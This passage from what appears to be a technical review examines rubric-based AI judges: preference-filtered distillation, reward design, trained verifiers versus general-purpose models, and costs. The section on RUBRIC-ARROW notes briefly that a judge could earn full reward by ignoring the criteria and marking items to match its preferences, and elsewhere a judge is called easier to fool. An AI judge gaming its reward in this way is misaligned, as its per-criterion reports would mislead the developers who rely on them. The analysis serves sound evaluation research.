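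The other reason is that a teacher shown the label can fit its verdicts to it. If it is told that the second response lost, it may mark a criterion as unmet there and overlook the same fault in the first. The scores would then match the label almost every time, so checking them against the label would reveal little. If the teacher hasn't seen the label, agreement is at least some evidence that the verdicts are right.

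These arguments are plausible, but Liu and Wang didn't test them by training a second student on traces from a teacher that had seen the labels. They compare ReVeR with systems whose rubrics came from contrasting two responses, but those systems also use different base models and judge responses in pairs.

Even when the label is hidden, the filter biases the training set by affecting which mistakes remain, though it leaves the text of each trace unchanged.

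### How much the student learned

The table shows preference accuracy for the untrained Qwen3.5-4B, ReVeR after distillation, and the teacher, all under the same judging procedure. Ties and invalid verdicts count as errors. The average covers all eleven test sets, seven of which are in the table.

| | Untrained | Distilled | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval pairs | 70.7 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| IFBench pairs | 61.9 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
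| RewardBench 2, instruction following | 27.7 | 51.5 | 53.1 |
| RubricBench, chat | 48.8 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 51.4 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 53.5 | 71.6 | 81.9 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 51.3 | 59.3 | 69.2 |
| Average | 57.0 | 68.1 | 71.7 |

Distillation closed about three-quarters of the gap between the untrained model and its teacher. On the three instruction-following sets at the top of the table, the student is about as accurate as the teacher. Many of these instructions set requirements a program can check, such as word limits and forbidden words, and a small model can learn to write such programs. The student remains about ten points behind on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, since learning how the teacher grades doesn't give a model with 4 billion parameters the teacher's knowledge.

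When the student judged each response five times and averaged the scores, its preference accuracy rose to 73.5%, slightly above that of a single judgment by the teacher.

The 11.1-point gain comes from distillation and filtering together. Separating their effects would require training another student on the same number of unfiltered pairs, and Liu and Wang report no such test in the main text or appendices. The student might have learned nearly as much from unfiltered traces.

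The published results also don't include criterion-level accuracy against gold verdicts for either the teacher or the student. They show that ReVeR's scores usually put two responses in the right order, but not how often its verdict on a single criterion is correct.

### What the filter misses

The number of wrong verdicts the filter removes depends on how many of them change the ranking. Suppose a rubric has two hard rules with equal weight. Only the preferred response meets the first, the *separating* criterion, and both responses meet the second, the *shared* criterion. The teacher has an independent 10% chance of getting each of the four verdicts wrong.

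Let *a* be the verdict on the separating criterion for the preferred response minus the verdict for the rejected one, and let *b* be the same difference for the shared criterion. Each can be 1, 0 or −1, with these probabilities:

| | 1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (separating, truly 1) | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| *b* (shared, truly 0) | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

A pair passes if *a* + *b* is greater than 0. This happens when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 (probability 0.664), when both are 1 (0.073), or when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 (0.016), so about 75% of pairs pass.

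Before filtering, 34% of pairs contain at least one wrong verdict. All four verdicts are right with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.656, and the filter keeps every such pair. It keeps 0.753 of all pairs, so 1 − 0.656/0.753, or 13%, of the kept pairs contain a wrong verdict. The error rate falls from 10% to about 1% on the separating criterion, but only to 7% on the shared criterion.

The remaining errors on the shared criterion are also concentrated in the rejected response, where the error rate rises to 13%, while on the preferred response it falls to about 1%. If the teacher wrongly marks the criterion as unmet in the rejected response, the gap between the two scores widens, so the pair is more likely to pass the filter. The same mistake on the preferred response narrows the gap, and the filter usually removes the pair.

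If neither response met the shared criterion, the errors that pass the filter would mostly give the preferred response credit it didn't earn. Either way, the student's training data has too many examples in which the preferred response is marked higher on criteria that both responses meet or both fail. The student may learn to let its overall impression of a response influence every verdict, which item-by-item grading is supposed to prevent.

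ReVeR's rubrics average about five criteria, and the filter weakens as rubrics get longer. The table compares the example above with a rubric that has one separating criterion and four shared ones, again with independent errors of 10%. All figures are percentages.

| | Two criteria | Five criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a wrong verdict, before filtering | 34 | 65 |
| Pairs that pass | 75 | 66 |
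| Kept pairs with a wrong verdict | 13 | 47 |
| Error rate, separating criterion | 1 | 3 |
| Error rate, shared criteria, preferred response | 1 | 3 |
| Error rate, shared criteria, rejected response | 13 | 14 |

Almost half of the kept pairs now contain a mistake, and the average error rate on the shared criteria is 8.6%, barely below the original 10%. These figures depend on the assumed error rate and on having only one separating criterion, so they don't estimate ReVeR's error rate, but they show that a set of traces can pass a preference filter and still contain many wrong verdicts.

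The calculation is still too favourable because it assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the teacher misreads the shared criterion in the same way in both responses, on 10% of pairs. Its two verdicts are then always equal, so they never affect the ranking, and the filter leaves the criterion's error rate at 10% among the kept pairs.

Such errors are likely in practice. Peng and colleagues found that leading judges sometimes add a condition that the criterion doesn't contain, and a judge that does this when grading one response will often do it when grading the other. A flaw in the rubric, such as ReVeR's requirement of a lowercase p, also affects both responses.

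Failed programs can cause similar errors. During data collection, a program failed in 17.2% of the traces, and the teacher had no second call in which to repair it. If the same mistake in the code affects both responses, the teacher may mark a met requirement as unmet in both, and the pair can still pass the filter because of another criterion.

ReVeR's score formula also leaves many principle grades unchecked. When one response meets more hard rules than the other, the principle grades can't change the ranking, so a pair can pass the filter even if those grades are nonsense. On the test sets, the two responses met different numbers of hard rules in about 58% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, where the ranking depended on the principle grades, the average grade favoured the preferred response only 58% to 59% of the time. Weak filtering may be one reason, but principles also cover qualities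 that are harder to judge.

The filter discards some correct traces. When a preference rests on something outside the rubric, correct verdicts can produce a tie or rank the pair in the opposite order to the preference. Liu and Wang write that the filter mostly removes judgments that contradict the preference label, which is true by construction but doesn't show how often those judgments were wrong.

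One of the five datasets, which Liu and Wang took from an earlier project called OpenRubrics, contains instructions with requirements that a program can check. Programs appear to have labelled the pairs in that project, marking a response as preferred if it passed every check. Wrong labels should therefore be rare, yet the teacher failed on 22.8% of these pairs. The teacher's own errors, failed programs and incomplete rubrics probably caused most of those failures.

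Liu and Wang have released the traces, so anyone can measure the remaining errors by having people label a sample of the verdicts. The sample should include criteria on which the teacher's verdicts for the two responses differed and criteria on which they matched. The independent errors that survive the filter mostly appear in the first group, while misreadings that affect both responses appear in the second. With 400 verdicts from each group and a true error rate of 10%, each group's estimated error rate would be accurate to within about three percentage points.

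### Filtering the rubric instead of the verdicts

Other projects use preference labels at different points. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) use them to write and filter rubrics. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) uses them to sort rubrics into helpful and misleading ones. The table compares these methods with ReVeR and with those of Xie and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues.

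| Project | What the model sees when it writes training rubrics | Use of the label | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wang | The instruction | Filters rubrics and verdicts together | A verdict per criterion |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | Both responses and the label | Guides and filters rubrics | The better response |
| Liu, Yan and colleagues | Profiles of the preferred and rejected responses | Guides and filters rubrics | The better response |
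| Xie and colleagues | Both responses and the label | Guides, tests and revises rubrics | The better response |
| Jiang and colleagues | The instruction, after a start on OpenRubrics data | Filters the first traces, then serves as a reward | A verdict per criterion |
| Kawabata and Sugawara | The instruction and both responses | Sorts rubrics and serves as a reward | The better response |

In OpenRubrics, a language model is given an instruction, two responses and a label marking the preferred one, and writes criteria that explain the preference. The same model then compares the responses using this rubric, and Liu, Xu and colleagues keep the rubric if the model picks the preferred response. They train one model to write such rubrics from the instruction alone and another to choose between two responses. Their models with 8 billion parameters averaged 70.1% preference accuracy over ten test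 sets, compared with 57.7% for the untrained base model when it wrote and applied its own rubrics.

The label check is weaker here than in ReVeR because the rubric's author already knew which response was preferred. If only the preferred response contains a table, the criterion "presents the information in a table" separates the pair and passes the check, even if the user never needed a table. A rubric can therefore pass the check without describing the task.

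Contrasting the responses can also make the model miss requirements. If both responses ignore the user's word limit, the limit doesn't explain why one of them is better, so the model may leave it out of the rubric. A judge that later grades a new response against that rubric won't check its length.

Rubric-ARM, whose generator also learned from contrasting responses, produced a poor criterion for the savings question. It was a hard rule that the response must multiply "the given annual amount" by the number of years, but the user had given no annual amount. Rubric-ARM chose the response with the wrong arithmetic in all six runs because that response at least gave a number. One case can't show how often this happens or whether the contrastive training caused it.

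CDRRM tries to make the contrast more precise. A model first analyses each response separately on the dimensions that matter for the instruction, such as logical consistency or safety, and must quote the passage that supports each finding. A teacher model then turns the differences into a short rubric, which Liu, Yan and colleagues keep if a judge using it picks the response labelled as preferred. They needed only 3,000 examples to train the rubric generator. An untrained judge with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8% over three preference benchmarks using the generator's rubrics, and training the judge on another 3,000 examples raised this to 87.0%.

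The trained generator also reads both responses before it writes a rubric. This works for choosing between two responses, but it gives no fixed standard for grading one response alone or ranking many responses to the same prompt.

Liu, Yan and colleagues also tested how much each criterion contributes to preference accuracy. Most rubrics in the existing dataset they examined had at least seven criteria. They removed a few criteria at random, together with the matching reasoning, and retrained the judge. Its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points from a baseline of 95.65%, and they concluded that many criteria were redundant.

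A criterion can matter to the user, though, even if it doesn't help distinguish a particular pair of responses. Both responses may meet it, or other criteria may already decide the choice. If removing a criterion barely changes preference accuracy, a judge could also get many verdicts on it wrong without the errors showing up in a check against the preference labels.

### A rubric learned from 70 pairs

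Auto-Rubric, a method from Xie and colleagues, learns one general rubric that an existing judge can use for any prompt, without training a model. For each preference pair, a language model writes criteria that explain the preference, and a judge uses them to choose between the two responses. If the judge picks the wrong response, the language model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

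The criteria from different pairs overlap heavily, so the method then selects a small, varied set. It represents each criterion as a vector whose direction depends on its meaning. With *E* as the matrix of these vectors, *n* as the number of criteria and ε as a tolerance, it looks for the set with the largest *coding rate*:

*C* = ½ log det(*I* + *E*ᵀ*E* / (ε²*n*)).

The coding rate is high when the vectors point in different directions and low when many criteria have nearly the same meaning. The method repeatedly adds the criterion that raises the rate most and stops when the gain becomes too small.

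After 70 pairs, new criteria added little. The final rubric had about 60 criteria under five headings, and it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 6.5 points, to 80.9%. A version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on the same base model and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. Comparing 70 pairs with 26 million exaggerates the rubric's advantage, because Qwen3-8B had already learned a great deal about good responses in its own training, and the rubric mainly helps it apply that knowledge.

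Repeated revision also makes the label check easier to pass. Suppose a poor set of criteria has a 30% chance of picking the preferred response, and each revision is an independent attempt. After five attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the preference label is wrong, revising until the check passes selects criteria that justify the mistake. ReVeR avoids this problem by giving the teacher one attempt per pair.

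*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the same idea to generated and edited images, with five candidate rubrics per pair. It fairly calls the label check "a weak safeguard against self-reinforcing errors". The resulting rubrics still raised the preference accuracy of three judges by 1.7 to 6.3 points across four benchmarks, so a rubric can help a judge choose between images even if nobody has checked its individual criteria.

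### Preference labels as a reward

A filter uses the preference label once, to keep or discard a finished trace. RUBRIC-ARROW also uses the label as a reward in reinforcement learning to train the judge and the rubric generator.

Jiang and colleagues begin with a short round of distillation, using rubrics from OpenRubrics and verdicts from GPT-5 mini. They keep a pair only if the preferred response scores higher. They train the generator and judge on these traces before reinforcement learning starts, so this method also depends on filtered data. Reinforcement learning then alternates between the two models, training one while the other stays fixed.

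When it is the judge's turn, it grades each response several times. A grading of the preferred response earns a reward of 1 if its score is above the rejected response's average score, and 0 otherwise. A grading of the rejected response earns 1 if its score is below the preferred response's average, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge gives the preferred response 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and the rejected response 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, so the gradings of 0.4 and 0.7 earn 0 and the other four earn 1.

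On its turn, the generator writes several rubrics for the same instruction, and the fixed judge grades both responses against each rubric. A rubric earns 1 if the preferred response scores higher and −1 if it doesn't. The shortest successful rubric can earn a small bonus, which discourages the generator from adding needless criteria.

To reduce ties, RUBRIC-ARROW scores each criterion by subtracting the probability the judge gives to "false" from the probability it gives to "true". On pairs from InFoBench, this resolved 98 of 140 ties correctly, compared with 63 when Jiang and colleagues used random probabilities instead. On IFBench, it resolved 68 of 115 correctly, compared with 67 with random probabilities, so the judge's probabilities helped break ties on only one of the two sets.

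Before training, the base model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 57.3% over ten preference test sets when it graded each response separately. The first round of distillation raised the average to 69.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 73.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came before reinforcement learning, from GPT-5 mini's traces filtered by the preference labels. As with ReVeR, there is no comparison with unfiltered traces.

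Like the filter, the reward does not distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. It depends on a response's total score, so every verdict in a trace gets the same reward. If the judge wrongly marks a shared criterion as unmet in the rejected response, that response's score falls further below the preferred response's average, and the trace is more likely to earn the reward. A judge could ignore the criteria, mark every item as met in responses it prefers and unmet in the others, and earn the full reward as long as its preferences match the labels.

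Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the variation between gradings is random and symmetric, the expected reward is above one half exactly when the preferred response has the higher mean score. This supports using the reward to learn rankings, but the proof does not cover verdicts on single criteria. Their experiments measure preference accuracy and the quality of policies trained with the scores, so they would not detect whether a judge had stopped following the rubric closely.

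Liu and Wang tried the generator's half of this approach on ReVeR. Using 7,118 pairs, they kept the judge fixed and rewarded the generator when its rubric led the judge to score the preferred response higher. Average preference accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but the rubrics agreed less with expert-written ones.

C2 addresses a different risk, which is that a judge can do worse with a bad rubric than with none. For each pair, Kawabata and Sugawara have a model write 16 rubrics. They measure the judge's *margin*, the log-probability it gives to the correct choice minus that of the wrong one, with and without each rubric. A rubric is helpful if the judge chooses correctly with it and the margin rises, and misleading if the judge chooses wrongly and the margin falls.

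The generator learns to prefer the most helpful rubric to the most misleading one. The judge learns to decide whether a rubric is helpful before it chooses a response. If it finds the rubric misleading, it chooses again without it.

To see how much rubric quality matters, Kawabata and Sugawara tested 300 hard pairs that each had at least one good and one bad rubric. A judge based on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. GPT-5 had rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one, so some of this difference follows from the definition of a good rubric. Still, the rubric's content clearly affects the judge's verdicts.

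On four preference benchmarks, C2 with Qwen3-8B averaged 78.5%. A judge trained on the same preference labels without rubrics averaged 74.7%, and adding rubrics from the untrained model raised this only to 75.6%. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the judge without rubrics, but on RewardBench it stayed about two points ahead even when that judge used extra votes to match C2's token use.

Kawabata and Sugawara also trained a version without the misleading rubrics. It averaged 80.7% accuracy over three of the benchmarks, compared with 83.5% for the full version, a larger drop than they got from replacing either the trained generator or the trained judge. ReVeR's filter discards the comparable part of its data, more than 8,000 pairs that the teacher ranked in the wrong order. Some of these pairs could be useful as examples of bad grading, but only after someone has separated the teacher's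 mistakes from cases where the rubric or the preference label was wrong.

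## Trained verifiers compared with general-purpose models

Training makes a judge better than the model it started from, but a developer can often do better by prompting a stronger model. Liu and Wang's ReVeR, for example, still trailed its teacher by 3.6 points of preference accuracy after distillation. On human-labelled criteria, the best trained verifiers have roughly matched strong general-purpose models of their time, mostly on material similar to their training data. No trained verifier seems to have clearly beaten the current frontier models on independent labels in a published test.

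### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test compares the trained verifier and the general-purpose model on the same responses, criteria and prompt, and scores both against the same gold labels. Those labels should also come from a source that neither model learned from. Developers often skip this requirement because the easiest test set to get is part of the training data.

Suppose that 80% of the criteria are clear, and that a trained verifier and a general-purpose model are each right on 90% of those. The other 20% are ambiguous, and the annotators settled them by a rule of their own that the criteria don't mention. The verifier was trained on the same annotators' verdicts and has learned the rule, so it is right on 90% of the ambiguous criteria too, while the general-purpose model is right on half. The verifier scores 90% overall and the general-purpose model 82%. If a second team settles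 the ambiguous criteria by an unrelated rule, both score 82% against that team's labels. The eight-point lead is useful to a developer who needs verdicts by the first team's rule, but it doesn't mean the trained verifier reads responses better.

In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 1,483 marks that the course examiner had given to handwritten exam answers, then tested it on 291 more of the examiner's marks. Fine-tuning raised the model's weighted kappa with the examiner from 0.599 to 0.727. Two other lecturers marked the same 291 criteria, and the average weighted kappa between the three people was only 0.551.

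The model had probably learned the examiner's habits as well as how to mark. It gave exactly the examiner's mark 61% of the time, up from 29% before training. The two lecturers agreed exactly with each other only 20% of the time. Tonmoy and colleagues also attribute the result to the model being calibrated to one examiner. Comparing the model's marks with the two lecturers' marks, before and after training, would show how much of the gain carries over to other markers.

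The same problem arises when the labels come from a model. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes judges with 1.7 billion parameters trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. The test labels also came from GPT-4o, so the scores measure how closely the judges match GPT-4o, including its mistakes.

A fair test also needs prompts that the verifier hasn't seen in training. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges on new responses to familiar and unfamiliar questions, and nearly all the fine-tuned judges did worse on the unfamiliar ones. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concluded that a judge fine-tuned on one task with a fixed prompt becomes a classifier for that task. Both studies concern judges in general, and the models in the second are old, but a verifier trained on one kind of rubric could have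 the same weakness.

Using the same prompt for a trained verifier and a general-purpose model can favour the verifier, because it was trained with that prompt. The general-purpose model may do better if it grades criteria one at a time or gets a stricter instruction. The fairest comparison gives both models the same information and runs each with its best settings, chosen using labelled examples outside the test set.

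### Meta's verifier, trained on human verdicts

He and colleagues trained a verifier to provide rewards for the experiments described in the first section. The training data consisted of verdicts and short reasons from annotators at the data company Surge, including those in the hiking example. They started from Llama 4 Maverick and trained it in two stages.

1. *Supervised training* used about 5,000 prompts. The model read the user's prompt, the response and the rubric, and learned to reproduce the annotator's reasons and verdicts.
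2. *Reinforcement learning* used about 14,000 prompts. The model wrote its own reason and verdict for each criterion, and its reward was the share of its verdicts that matched the annotator's.

The reward is plain accuracy, so on the hiking rubric, a verifier that disagreed with the annotator on one of the seven criteria would earn 6/7, or 0.86. A verifier that marked all seven as "met" without reading the response would earn the same score.

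He and colleagues then compared four judges with human labels they had held out from training.

| | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 |
| After supervised training | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 0.723 |

They call the measure an average F1 but don't say which kind. It is unlikely to be F1 for "met", because a judge that always answers "met" scores far above 0.515 on that measure when most criteria are met (0.89 in the example in the first section). If it is macro F1, the untrained model was only slightly better than a judge that answers without reading anything, which would explain why it had so much room to improve.

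The large gain of 0.213 over the base model is good evidence that human verdicts can turn a poor judge into a usable one. He and colleagues also conclude that both stages are necessary, but they didn't test reinforcement learning without the supervised stage. The second stage also used almost three times as many prompts as the first, so some of its gain may come from the extra data.

The comparison with o3-mini is less informative, because a difference of 0.005 is too small to rank the two judges, especially without confidence intervals. The held-out labels also came from the same annotation effort as the training labels, so the verifier was trained on thousands of examples of how these annotators decide doubtful cases, while o3-mini was not. The trained verifier might well fall behind o3-mini on another team's labels.

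o3-mini is also a small reasoning model from early 2025, and He and colleagues tested no stronger one. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, with the best scoring above 90% balanced accuracy on the research reports that Peng and colleagues used. Those reports have different criteria, so that figure can't be compared with 0.728. Fine-tuning a newer base model in the same way might also produce a better verifier. The result supports training as a way to match a good general-purpose judge of the time, and as a possible defence against gaming, since He and colleagues found the untrained judge easier to fool.

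### Learning from a model, tested by people

*IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a fair test, because language models produced its training verdicts and people produced most of its test labels. The researchers collected 55,000 instructions with two responses each. DeepSeek-R1 graded every response five times against a checklist, and the researchers cleaned up its verdicts in several steps.

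- Two other models checked every explanation and whether the verdict followed from it. About 11% of the data failed.
- For criteria about length, a program counted the words or characters, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its verdict to fit the count.
- The majority verdict on each criterion stayed in the data only if at least 75% of the remaining gradings agreed with it.
- Of the explanations that supported this verdict, the researchers kept the one most similar to the others.

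People checked 353 of the resulting verdicts and found 96% correct. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the data. In a second stage, they trained the model to prefer a corrected version of its own grading to the original. The two versions differed only on the criteria it had got wrong, which focused the training on those errors.

The test had four sets, with 5,335 criteria in total. People labelled three sets, and a program checked the fourth, Multi-IF. The table gives macro F1 for each set. IF-CRITIC and DeepSeek-R1 graded the whole checklist in one call. For Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini, the table shows whichever setting gave each model the higher average.

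| | EvalCritic | CFBench | TRACE | Multi-IF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-CRITIC, 14B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.895 | 0.866 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one criterion per call | 0.816 | 0.864 | 0.818 | 0.930 | 0.857 |
| o4-mini, whole checklist | 0.832 | 0.848 | 0.782 | 0.932 | 0.849 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.745 | 0.883 | 0.815 |

IF-CRITIC beat its teacher on all four sets, by five points on average. This can happen when the training data contains the teacher's verdicts after voting and correction, which are better than its single-attempt verdicts. IF-CRITIC has only 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model from the same family, averaged 0.668 without this training.

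IF-CRITIC's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is much less secure, because it depends on EvalCritic, a set whose criteria came from IF-CRITIC's own checklist generator. Without that set, Gemini 3 Pro averages 0.871 and IF-CRITIC 0.865. In late 2025, the two seem to have been about equally good at checking whether a chat response follows instructions.

Wen and colleagues also tested training on unfiltered verdicts, a comparison missing from the preference-filtering studies in the previous section. Without filtering, macro F1 fell by 5 to 12 points, depending on the set. This benefit may not carry over to preference filters, which check only which response has the higher total, whereas Wen and colleagues' filter examines individual verdicts. The most useful single step was counting with a program, and leaving it out lowered scores by 3 to 7 points.

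Wen and colleagues also tested a version of IF-CRITIC trained to grade one criterion per call. It scored 2 to 4 points lower than the version that grades the whole checklist at once. Grading criteria together hurt many of the prompted judges discussed earlier, but training can apparently teach a model to do it well, at least for short responses. They also found that QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model that scored lower than IF-CRITIC, took about 13 times as long as IF-CRITIC to grade responses for one form of training.

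Not all fine-tuned judges check constraints reliably. Four models trained to compare responses or score their overall quality picked the response that met every constraint between 46% and 77% of the time, compared with 88% to 98% for IF-CRITIC. Wen and colleagues excluded pairs that IF-CRITIC scored as ties, which exaggerates the gap but probably doesn't explain all of it.

### A smaller verifier with a less certain score

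Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, distilled a verifier with 8 billion parameters from Qwen3-32B. They trained it on the larger model's grading traces for pairs of responses from a 2,000-prompt portion of OpenRubrics, keeping only the traces whose scores agreed with the preference labels. The verifier grades all the criteria in one pass. It reached 93.2% accuracy on 1,500 held-out pairs, compared with 86.3% for Qwen3-8B without this training.

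Yu, Xu and colleagues call this "rubric-level judgment accuracy", but the only reference labels they mention are OpenRubrics' preference labels, so the figure is most likely preference accuracy rather than accuracy on single verdicts. Even an untrained judge can also score high easily on OpenRubrics, because its label check kept only rubrics that favour the preferred response.

No published score exists for the 32B teacher on the same pairs, so it isn't clear what the student lost by being smaller. The result supports using distillation to make an 8B model a better judge of one dataset's pairs, but it doesn't help a developer choose between the student and a larger general-purpose model.

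### Decision models

Jev, the classifier mentioned earlier, is a *decision model*, a type of model that returns probabilities instead of written reasoning. Another is Perplexity's Decider, a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Most of the Decider's 626,000 training examples are ordinary classification tasks, not rubric grading. Jev's developer, TypeSafe, hasn't disclosed the model's training data.

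Rao and Callison-Burch compared them with three of the cheaper language models in September and October 2026. Every judge received the same 5,003 combinations of response and criterion, with the same wording of each criterion and no examples. The items came from seven public benchmarks with human labels and formed nine test sets. RiceChem and HealthBench have yes/no criteria, while the others mostly have ordered levels. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that exactly matched the human label when the language models graded one criterion per call. For test sets where several people rated each item, the last column shows how often one rater matched the average of the others.

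| | Jev | Decider | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry answers) | 81.0 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 | – |
| HealthBench (medical replies) | 77.1 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 | – |
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 13.4 | 47.1 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 51.4 |
| FED (single chatbot turns) | 56.2 | 50.1 | 57.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 | 63.8 |
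| FED (whole dialogues) | 48.6 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 56.9 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 48.6 | 63.1 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 | – |
| LFQA (long answers) | 68.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 55.4 |
| USR (chat about a given topic) | 62.0 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| USR (chat in a persona) | 56.4 | 57.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 72.6 |

Each decision model was compared with three language models on nine test sets, making 27 comparisons per decision model. Jev was significantly better in four and worse in four, and the Decider was better in eight and worse in five. In the rest, the two models were roughly equal or there was too little data to tell.

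Six of the Decider's eight wins are on ELLIPSE and HelpSteer2. The Decider's training data includes HelpSteer2's human grades, so its three wins there may come from having learned how those raters grade. Rao and Callison-Burch have no explanation for its result on ELLIPSE.

Exact accuracy can also be misleading on HelpSteer2, where always giving the most common grade is right 60.0% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three language models. These judges still detect real differences between responses. Their average weighted kappa against the human labels is 0.31, whereas a constant grade would have a kappa of 0. HelpSteer2's human grades for correctness correlate at 0.94 with its grades for overall helpfulness, which suggests that raters often graded their general impression instead of correctness. LFQA's labels have a similar weakness, since knowing only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit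 user wrote the answer is enough to predict 68.1% of them. No judge did significantly better.

Jev is much cheaper than the three language models. It graded all nine sets for $0.063, while Luna cost 29 times as much, DeepSeek 66 times and Gemini 325 times. At those rates, a million verdicts on similarly short texts would cost about $13 with Jev, $370 with Luna, $830 with DeepSeek and $4,100 with Gemini. The Decider is slightly cheaper than Jev. The language models cost less when they grade a whole rubric in one call, but still at least 16 times as much as Jev.

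Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the comparison with whole-rubric grading, with more reasoning effort and with a more expensive model from each of the three vendors. In each repeat, the decision models did significantly worse in at most 6 of the 27 comparisons. The study did not include a flagship model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used one default prompt for all the language models, so it doesn't show how well a carefully prompted frontier model would judge.

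The two kinds of judge can be combined in a *cascade*, in which the decision model grades everything and passes only its least confident verdicts to a language model. This mostly saves money. On HealthBench, a cascade that started with Jev matched Gemini at 16% of Gemini's cost, and on seven of the nine sets it matched the best language model for less than half the price. With the cheaper language models, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the test data.

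A cascade gains accuracy only if its two judges make different mistakes. Language models repeated almost all of Jev's most confident errors. They also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's errors, when about 48% would be expected if the errors were independent. A trained judge of a different design is therefore a good substitute for a cheap language model, but it is unreliable for catching that model's mistakes.

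### Choosing among general-purpose models

Many developers choose a general-purpose model on accuracy and price instead of training a verifier. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, needed to choose a judge to provide rewards, so they collected human verdicts on two to six responses per prompt for 500 everyday prompts and 500 scientific ones. The rubrics averaged 10 criteria for the everyday prompts and 18 for the scientific ones.

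Each judge's score is its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a judge that returns only yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy. The judges averaged 0.811 on the everyday prompts and 0.768 on the scientific ones.

Rezaei and colleagues then plotted the judges' AUC against their cost and kept only those that no other judge beat on both measures. The same judges remained for both sets of prompts, so a developer might be able to choose a judge on one domain and use it in another, but two domains are too few to rely on this. Rezaei and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini as a compromise between accuracy and cost, because training requires grading many responses to every prompt.

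*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, uses agreement between experts as the standard for a model grader's accuracy. Two experts and three models graded the same responses to 101 tasks. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. The models' average kappa with the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Since GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, the researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

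*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, turns this approach into a written rule. The researchers choose among the judges that are not clearly worse than the best one, preferring a model that runs on their own machines and otherwise taking the cheapest commercial model per verdict. If the judge and a tested model come from the same developer, they also report that model's rank under a second judge. *ProfBench* (2025) scores a judge by its macro F1 minus a penalty for grading some models' responses more generously than others'.

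Specialist material doesn't always seem to require a specially trained verifier. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, an open general-purpose model, on HealthBench's physician labels without tuning it. The model's macro F1 against individual physicians was 0.698, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. A verifier trained on these labels could learn the physicians' average tendencies, but the physicians disagree so often that it would have little room to score higher.

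The choice of judge matters least when the rubric includes the correct answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had low-cost models grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges for 0.2%. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference, and six frontier models gave nearly the same scores. These figures measure agreement between judges, not accuracy against human labels.

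### When training pays off

Human verdicts are so expensive that saving money is rarely reason enough to train a verifier on them. He et al. used about 19,000 prompts. If the rubrics were as long as those in their benchmark, which average 7.6 criteria, the annotators gave over 140,000 verdicts. At an assumed $1 each, a tenth of what a RuVerBench label costs, those verdicts would cost about $140,000. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs about 0.4 cents per verdict on short texts, so even a verifier that cost nothing to run would have to replace about 34 million Gemini verdicts to pay for its labels. The training run in *Rubricon* needs about 1.8 million verdicts when each criterion has its own call, so the verifier would have to be used for about 19 such runs.

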